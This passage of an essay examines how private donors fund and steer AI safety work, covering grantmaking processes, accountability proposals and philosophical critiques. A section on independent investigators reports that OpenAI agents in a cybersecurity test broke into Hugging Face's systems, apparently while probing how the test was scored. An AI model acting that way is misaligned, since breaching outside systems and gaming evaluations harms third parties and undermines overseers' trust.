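Ana and Ben share the lab's first $90,000 in costs, and Ben alone pays the extra $30,000 that only he thought worthwhile. Neither can veto the other's choices.

Ben could cheat by pretending not to care about the lab until Ana had paid for it. She would then cover the first $90,000 alone, and Ben could give the $30,000 he saved to the course. Mowshowitz (2026), who has been an evaluator for Tallinn's fund four times, concedes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people can game the process a little but thinks others would notice. His answer is convincing for a small group whose members expect to work together again, but less so for a large one.

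A funder without time to study applicants can draw similar curves for evaluators and let the best evaluators direct the money. Tallinn did this in 2025 with twelve evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $2 million for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from making dangerous viruses. Tallinn also appointed three evaluators to consider fairness and three to consider freedom. The fairness evaluators directed $1.8 million, about 5% of the total, while the freedom evaluators directed $14 million, far more than the fund had expected.

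Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in 2026, opens the same process to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. It expected to distribute $15–25 million in its first round. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders matched it, and Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform charges another 3%. An evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000 whether or not the grants do any good, so the fee rewards persuading funders as well as judging applicants.

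The process also takes a lot of time. Mowshowitz says that Tallinn's fund had more than 200 applications in its 2026 round and asked evaluators for about 30 hours of work, which is less than nine minutes per application. He spent much longer and still felt short of time. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators skip subjects they don't know well, which should help, but an unusual project might then have no qualified reader.

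### Are the grantmakers too insular?

Some applicants for AI safety grants complain that nearly all the grantmakers come from the same small community and that few have worked for an ordinary foundation. They also say that funders judge most policy proposals without written scoring rules. Many public funders publish such rules, so a housing charity, for example, can see how many points it gets for each target it meets. Without them, applicants cannot tell what results the funder expects, and the funder cannot easily check whether its staff favour people they know.

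Funders and grantees are closely connected. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were among the evaluators for Tallinn's fund in 2025, when MIRI received $1.6 million, the third-largest grant on the published list. Only $46,000 of that came from their group of six evaluators, but in such a small field, evaluators will often know the people they are judging. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* discloses that Coefficient Giving is the charity's main funder and used to employ the guide's author.

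Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Coefficient, gave a partial reply when the organisation was still called Open Philanthropy. He agreed that his team had made too few grants because it struggled to hire qualified staff. But when the team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding. The grantmakers may have been doing well with limited time, or they may have recognised excellence mainly in projects like those they already funded. A search by the same people cannot show which explanation is right.

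Scoring rules would not fully solve the problem, because nobody can count averted catastrophes. A grantmaker from an ordinary foundation would face the same difficulty. But a funder could state in advance what it hopes a grant will achieve, such as three new safety tests that developers use, and publish whether that happened. The S-process helps somewhat by making evaluators put numbers on their judgements, but it does not require them to explain the numbers.

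Having several donors helps more than changing one donor's procedures, because a group that one donor rejects can survive if another disagrees. Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* reports that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation had stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and the online community around the website LessWrong. In 2025 Tallinn's fund recommended $777,000 for one such think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, and $1.3 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong.

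The new money may add fewer independent opinions than it seems to. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient's staff say they advise dozens of other AI safety funders, some of which have billions to give. This is convenient for donors without staff, but if Coefficient's grantmakers dislike an applicant, several other funders may follow their advice.

### What independent investigators can do

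In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that depend on donors, to investigate. In its report of 26 August, METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Other developers can use this finding to look for the same behaviour in their own tests.

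Coefficient Giving is Redwood's main source of money. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood ran on a $36 million grant. Coefficient has since said that its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years, about the same amount per year. Tallinn's fund recommended $548,000 for METR in 2025, including a promise of $428,000 to match other people's donations. METR says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits.

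The investigators could therefore criticise OpenAI without losing their main income. They still depended on the company for access, since OpenAI held the records of its agents' actions and reasoning. Only a law or a contract can guarantee such access, even when donors pay the investigators' salaries. An aviation investigator, for example, can demand an airline's records without being invited. If METR or Redwood became known for unfair or merely embarrassing criticism, an AI company could choose someone else next time.

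After the incident, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and Axios reported that day that the company would rewrite its safety rules. The outside reports came out eight days later, so their publication cannot have caused these changes, although the investigators may have shared their findings earlier. OpenAI resumed work on its largest planned training run two days after the reports came out. The investigators explained what had happened, but there is no good evidence that their work made OpenAI more cautious.

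Stan also warns that this kind of scrutiny increasingly depends on the value of AI companies. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares, as Anthropic has since done. Redwood's present grants come mainly from a fortune made at Facebook, so the warning is more about the future. But the weakness is real, because a serious AI accident would probably lower AI companies' share prices, leaving donors with less to give just when the public most needed independent investigators.

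### Where governments lead and where donors do

Donors spend more on alignment research than governments do. The UK's Alignment Project, the main public programme in this field, has £27 million (about $36 million). Coefficient's grant to Resolution is more than four times as large. The AI Security Institute, which runs the Alignment Project, received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and chose 60 for the first round.

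The British programme also relies partly on industry money. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft and a donor-funded AI safety fund contributed too. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argued that no single organisation can make AGI safe and that research outside the leading labs deserves support. This is true, and spreading the money across 60 projects makes it harder for OpenAI to influence any of them. But the institute that runs the programme also tests OpenAI's models, so it would be better if the government paid that share itself.

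In medical research, donors fill gaps in government funding. The US National Institutes of Health spends about $48 billion a year, nearly 400 times what the OpenAI Foundation has announced for health data. The Foundation can do the most good by paying for what the agency's usual grants don't cover, such as the files of failed drugs.

Allen had funded Ai2 for years before the National Science Foundation made its large commitment, and by then the institute had shown that it could build open models. A donor can take the risk of funding an unproven institute more easily than an agency that has to justify each grant to Congress.

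Donors may also take people away from governments. Resolution's founders include former alignment researchers from the AI Security Institute, and Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer. These researchers may achieve more at Resolution, with a larger budget and fewer official duties. But the institute can test companies' unreleased models, and needs people with the same skills to do that well.

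## Whether private donors should set AI's priorities

The donors who fund work on AI are unelected, but the systems and rules they promote would affect people who have never heard of them. Americans had similar worries about the Carnegie and Rockefeller foundations a century ago. Political philosophers have since developed several arguments for and against such giving, most of which are hard to apply to AI.

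### The argument from neglect

The simplest argument for donors is that neither companies nor governments will pay enough to prevent a worldwide disaster, so if the work is worth doing, someone else has to pay for it. Companies can't charge everyone they save, and most of the benefit of a government's spending would go to foreigners and to people not yet born, who can't vote.

Suppose a $1 billion programme would prevent $10 billion of harm, spread evenly over the world's population. A country with 4% of the world's people, roughly the American share, would gain $400 million, so it would lose $600 million if it paid the full cost itself. A donor who cared equally about everyone would count a net gain of $9 billion.

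The premises were truer in 2015 than they are today, because Britain now has a public institute for AI security and the leading companies do their own safety research. But donors still outspend governments on alignment, so the argument retains some force.

The main weakness of the argument from neglected work is that it only shows that somebody should pay for that work, not that whoever pays should also choose it. OpenAI and Microsoft helped fund Britain's Alignment Project, for example, but a government institute runs it.

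### Reich's case for experiments

Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, offers one, though he is no admirer of foundations. Reich, in *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society*, calls them "institutional oddities" because they answer to almost nobody, can follow a donor's wishes forever and receive generous tax subsidies. Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013) quotes his two arguments for tolerating them anyway. Under the pluralism argument, foundations with different ideas of the public good keep the government from imposing a single one. The discovery argument has three premises and a conclusion:

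1. Companies need profits and politicians need to win elections, so both avoid experiments that may fail or take decades.
2. Foundations don't have to please customers or voters, so they can run such experiments.
3. Citizens and officials can then adopt what works and reject the rest.
4. A democracy therefore has good reason to allow foundations that experiment, and even to subsidise them.

According to Stanford PACS's *Just Giving*, Reich's later book gives ordinary people's donations the role of supporting pluralism and foundations the role of discovery. That division suits AI safety, where one grantmaker supplies more than half of the money and there is little pluralism.

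Some donor-funded AI work fits the discovery argument well. Paul Allen paid for his institute for years before the National Science Foundation decided to put public money into the institute's open models. Donors also supported early testing of AI for dangerous abilities, which the British government then took on. In both cases, officials could have looked at the results and decided not to support the work.

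Much of the rest fails the third premise. A city can close an experimental school programme, but OpenAI also began as a donors' experiment, and voters cannot now undo its effect on the AI race. Donors also influence the people who are supposed to judge their ideas, by paying for advisers in Congress and for congressional election campaigns. In Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, Reich defends foundations' policy work when its ideas win over citizens and public officials, but an official's approval is a weaker test when a donor pays the official's adviser.

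Reich also values foundations for their patience, whereas donors such as Coefficient Giving are in a hurry because they think transformative AI may be close. They may be right to hurry, but the discovery argument doesn't justify it, and moving fast leaves outsiders less time to object.

Reich's other role for foundations fits AI better. CSIP's *Just Giving*, a review of his book, says he wants them to promote justice between generations, which states and markets tend to neglect. Preventing extinction would be an obvious example. But people who aren't born yet can't object when a donor misjudges their interests, so this role makes donors even less accountable.

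Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines*, a reply to Reich, raises the worry that foundations may displace public goods that a democratic people should provide for itself. The Horizon fellowships show how this could happen, since Congress has less reason to hire its own experts while donors supply them for free.

Reich asked the education historian Diane Ravitch, a critic of foundations, whether she would still object if they promoted school reforms she liked. The same test is useful for AI. A person who welcomes donors' spending to support safety bills but condemns investors' spending to oppose them may dislike the investors' aims more than the influence of wealth.

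### Whether generosity can subordinate people

The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that a gift can help people and still wrong them. Her 2022 book, *Private Virtues, Public Vices*, gives two reasons, according to a summary by its publisher, Open Road Media. Large gifts give the rich more influence over public life than other citizens have, and they can create paternalistic relationships, in which donors decide what is good for the people they help.

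Her argument starts from the premise that citizens of a democracy should relate to one another as equals. If one group comes to depend on another's judgement, the two are no longer equals, even when the judgement is good. In her view, as Boesch (2024) describes it in *Private virtues, public vices*, good giving therefore takes account of its effect on a society's democratic ideals as well as its benefits.

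A grant can avoid paternalism without making influence over AI more equal. The OpenAI Foundation lets community groups spend its grants as they like, but those groups have no say in how the foundation uses its control of OpenAI. If Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund paid cash to workers who had lost income because of AI, the workers could decide how to spend it, but they still would not have decided whether companies should build the systems that replaced them.

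The political philosopher Theodore Lechterman argues that private money spent on public ends may rival a community's authority to run its own affairs, according to UK Fundraising's summary in *The Tyranny of Generosity*. Capital Research Center's *Book Profile* (2024) quotes him as saying that giving can "flout and even corrode" democracy despite being well-meant, carefully planned and successful.

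According to *Response to Theodore M. Lechterman’s Review of Private Virtues, Public Vices*, Lechterman also sees a dilemma for effective altruists. Political institutions affect people's welfare enormously, so donors who want to do the most good have a strong reason to try to change them, perhaps undemocratically. If they hold back, they can only soften the effects of bad institutions.

The dilemma is especially hard for donors who fear an AI catastrophe. A malaria charity can hand out nets where the health ministry is failing, but no charity can help people after human extinction. If preventing a catastrophe requires new laws, these donors have to enter politics or give up on part of what they think is necessary.

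A hostile reviewer in Law & Liberty objects that generosity cannot tyrannise, because generosity is a virtue and tyrants disregard the common interest. This may be true of a donor's character, but Lechterman is writing about a donor's power. A kind donor who sets the priorities of a town's only hospital still leaves the town without a say in them. Breeze notes in *Critiquing the Critics* that books criticising philanthropy now have harsh titles. Lechterman's conclusion is milder than his title, since he thinks a democracy needs some philanthropy.

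Saunders-Hastings and Lechterman identify a real drawback, but it may be worth accepting. If a grant reliably cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, most people would probably forgive the donor for having too much influence. But nobody can check such a figure, and donors usually rely on their own estimate or on one from people they pay.

### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

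Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, criticise the study of existential risk from within. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge centre that Jaan Tallinn co-founded. They think a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. It combines three beliefs:

- Transhumanism holds that people should explore enhanced or post-human ways of living.
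- Total utilitarianism holds that the right action produces the most well-being in total, so adding happy people makes the world better.
- Strong longtermism holds that, in some situations at least, people ought to choose whatever is best for the very long-run future.

These beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. Bostrom defined existential risk to include a permanent failure to reach technological maturity, roughly the greatest possible control over nature. Under this definition, a future in which people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, even though many people would consider that future good.

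Cremer and Kemp argue that the public should help decide which risks to take, for three reasons. Deciding which futures to prevent requires moral values as well as science. The people who now decide are a small group with unusual values and rich supporters. Their remedies may also endanger everyone.

Their best example of a dangerous remedy comes from a 2019 paper by Bostrom. He discussed making everyone wear cameras and microphones, monitored by state officials, as a possible way to protect civilisation if some future invention let almost anyone destroy it. A person who fears dictatorship more than rogue inventors might see that system as the catastrophe to prevent.

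The evidence that the group is unrepresentative is uneven. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which under a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a survey in which 90% of transhumanists were men, but it dates from 2007 and covered members of a transhumanist association, not researchers on existential risk. Their evidence about money is stronger. They used Open Philanthropy's own database to count $196 million in grants on AI risks made by December 2021.

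A person can also fear AI without holding any of the three beliefs, since extinction would kill everyone now alive. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral views condemn extinction, and they recommend studying its causes separately from the question of which long-term future is best. This is good advice for donors too, because work to prevent mass death needs much less moral agreement than work to bring about a particular future.

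"Democratising Risk", a 2021 paper, complained that the field of existential risk studies rarely asked how to stop dangerous technologies. That complaint is now out of date, because the Future of Life Institute and MIRI, both donor-funded, have since campaigned to stop such technologies.

Advocates of public decisions rely partly on mathematical models in which diverse groups outperform less diverse groups whose members are individually better at solving problems. They also argue that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely. Citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended sweeping measures, including laws against ecocide (the mass destruction of nature), so ordinary people can take a global danger seriously.

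This is good evidence against leaving everything to experts, but it doesn't fully answer the argument from neglect. The climate assemblies had decades of measurements to consider, while AI catastrophe is still mostly a forecast. A national assembly also leaves out foreigners and future people, as a national election does. Cremer and Kemp want citizens of the whole world to deliberate, but no such assembly has any authority.

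### The unilateralist's curse

Donors with good motives can still do harm if each acts alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers steps that any one of several people could take and that would affect everybody. Each person estimates how much good the step would do, and some estimates are too high. The person who overestimates the most is the most likely to act, even if everyone else thinks the step is a bad idea.

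Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking a few could do little harm. Many other people could have imported them but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner may well have paid too much, because every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

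If each of N people has an independent chance p of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, the chance that at least one takes it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If five people each have a 10% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that all five refrain is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. The table compares this with a majority vote that everyone obeys.

| People able to act | Chance of the harmful step if each acts alone | Chance if they follow a majority vote |
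|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.1% |

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies, one of which is for people to share their information and reasoning before they decide. This may be slow, or dangerous if the information itself is hazardous, and people may still disagree afterwards.

People can also correct their own estimates, as sensible bidders do, by considering what it would mean if they were the only one in favour. In one example, the step's true value and the error in each estimate both typically differ from zero by about 1. If two people are able to act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. They don't need to talk to one another, but they need to know roughly how many others could act. Donors rarely have estimates precise enough for such a rule.

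The last remedy is for people to keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. The group might follow existing law or hold a vote. If a vote is impossible, each person can imagine the result. In 1974 American biologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They kept to the moratorium until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines the next year.

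It is hard to say who should vote on AI. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who could have gained the ability but thought it wrong to do so. MIRI, for example, abandoned its plan to build advanced AI because it expected the result to be fatal, so it would be left out of a vote among AI developers. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving everyone affected a vote, which is close to what Cremer and Kemp want.

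The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently, but many AI safety donors take advice from the same few grantmakers and read the same research. If all five donors always made the same mistakes, the chance of the harmful step would be only 10%, but a vote would not reduce it. If donors judged more independently, a vote would be more useful, but a rash act by one of them would also be more likely without a vote.

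The model also assumes good motives, whereas AI companies want to beat their rivals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model covers that separate danger. The first model also applies in reverse, when one participant can block a good plan. If five labs all had to join a beneficial pause, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the pause would have a 41% chance of failing.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that conformity might have made history worse. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access would probably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its case for acting alone on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures.

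Whether private donors should set AI's priorities should depend on whether others can undo what they do. A grant for a bad safety test wastes money, but another donor can fund a better test. Founding a leading lab or publishing a powerful model's weights is much harder to reverse, so if most other informed people oppose such a step, a donor should take their doubts very seriously.

### Are companies the real alternative?

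Defenders of donors can reply that critics compare donors with an ideal democracy. If AI donors stopped giving, voters would not take their place. Companies would still make most of the decisions, with fewer people checking them.

This reply is strong where donors fund scrutiny. METR and Redwood Research could investigate OpenAI's agents in 2026 without relying on OpenAI for income. The reply is much weaker where donors helped create the companies, as they did with DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, or where their own wealth is in AI shares. It also fails where elected officials were already acting. California's legislators would have passed some AI laws in 2024 without donor-funded groups, so those groups were competing for influence with ordinary voters as well as companies.

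In his reply in Boston Review, Reich saw no pressing need to limit the size of foundations. His reason was that the Gates Foundation then gave about $3 billion a year, compared with more than $350 billion that American companies and the federal government spent on research and development.

Coefficient Giving's budget is tiny next to the industry's capital spending, but it can be a large share of the funding in one field, so it can strongly affect which safety questions researchers outside the companies can afford to study. Reich's comparison therefore understates the influence of AI donors. And even if having donors is better than having companies alone, donors could be more accountable.

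### Ways to make donors accountable

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and it has had some effect. Cremer and Kemp could add up Open Philanthropy's AI grants because it published them. At least two child-safety groups left a coalition in 2026 after learning that OpenAI was paying for it. But disclosure only helps people who can act on what they learn, and a voter who dislikes a foundation's grants can't remove its directors. Donor-advised funds and advocacy nonprofits can also hide the donor's identity.

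Publicity can also make donors timid. Larry Kramer, who then ran the Hewlett Foundation, said that public opinion held foundations to account. Reich answered that a foundation worried about its reputation will avoid experiments that might fail, which removes the best reason for having foundations. He prefers to make foundations spend all their money by a set date. This would stop a donor from controlling how the money is used for centuries, but would do little to limit donors' influence over the next few years, when AI donors think the important decisions will be made.

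Two other contributors to the Boston Review debate proposed capping a foundation's assets at $5 billion or $15 billion. The OpenAI Foundation has $167 billion, about 11 times the higher cap. A cap on assets alone would force it to sell or give away most of its stake in OpenAI, but it would keep its greatest power, control of the company, which comes from special voting rights.

Another contributor, Seana Shiffrin, worried that donors who take seats on their grantees' boards make the grantees less independent, and Reich agreed. But a donor's seat can also be a check on management, as Open Philanthropy's was at OpenAI.

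Citizens' assemblies would give the public a direct say in AI's priorities. They work best when a government has promised to act on the result. An Irish assembly recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and voters agreed in a referendum the next year. France's climate assembly had a less certain route into law, and the government weakened or dropped many of its proposals. An assembly on AI would also depend heavily on whoever chose its question and expert witnesses. If a donor chose both, the donor would limit the options the public could consider.

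Saunders-Hastings suggested that citizens could apply for public grants for experiments, and that a jury or a lottery could choose the winners. Reich thought this no different from what the National Science Foundation does, but the agency relies mainly on expert reviewers. Private donors can use juries too. In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn let 50 residents divide €25 million of her money among 77 organisations. This shows that a jury can distribute money, but not that its grants do more good than a professional's. A jury would also need a lot of help to judge a proposal on the mathematics of neural networks.

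Pooled funds with outside evaluators keep the expertise and reduce each donor's control. The evaluators do change where money goes. In Tallinn's 2025 round, those assigned to consider freedom directed nearly eight times as much money as those assigned to consider fairness. But Tallinn chose the evaluators, so he gave up only part of his control.

Pooling money doesn't automatically prevent the unilateralist's curse. Under the S-process that Tallinn's fund uses, one enthusiastic evaluator can direct money to a project that the others consider harmful. Requiring a second approver helps, but an applicant whom one fund rejects can try another. Suppose five funds each require two people to agree, and each person has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project. Each fund would approve it 1% of the time, but the chance that at least one would is almost 5%. Funds should tell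 one another why they rejected projects that could do serious harm.

Taxation would take the decision away from donors, whose choices the US government already subsidises. A rich American who gives $1 million to charity may save about $350,000 in income tax, and other taxpayers have to make up the lost revenue or do without it. The economist Christopher Coyne compared setting up a foundation to buying a fancy car. Reich replied that anyone who believes this should want to abolish the tax break and charge sales tax on foundations.

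If Congress taxed the donors more and let them give less, it might not spend the money on AI safety. It gave the American AI Safety Institute only about $10 million. A supporter of the donors would say this neglect justifies their giving, while someone who favors democratic control could say that voters are entitled to prefer other things. Who is right depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, and partly on whether a majority has the right to take that risk on behalf of foreigners and future generations.

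Public research bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute can combine public authority with expert judgement. But governments can change their priorities for political reasons, as the British government did in 2025 when it ruled out work on bias at the institute. American agencies have faced similar pressure. The National Endowment for the Arts drew fury for funding a controversial photograph, and Reich points out that the Senate voted to stop nearly all of the National Science Foundation's political science research.

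Donors can fund public bodies without running them. When Open Philanthropy supported the National Science Foundation's programme on safe AI, the agency made the awards, but Open Philanthropy still influenced the subject by offering to help pay for it. A donor who wanted to give up that influence would have to let the agency choose the subject, even if it chose something else.
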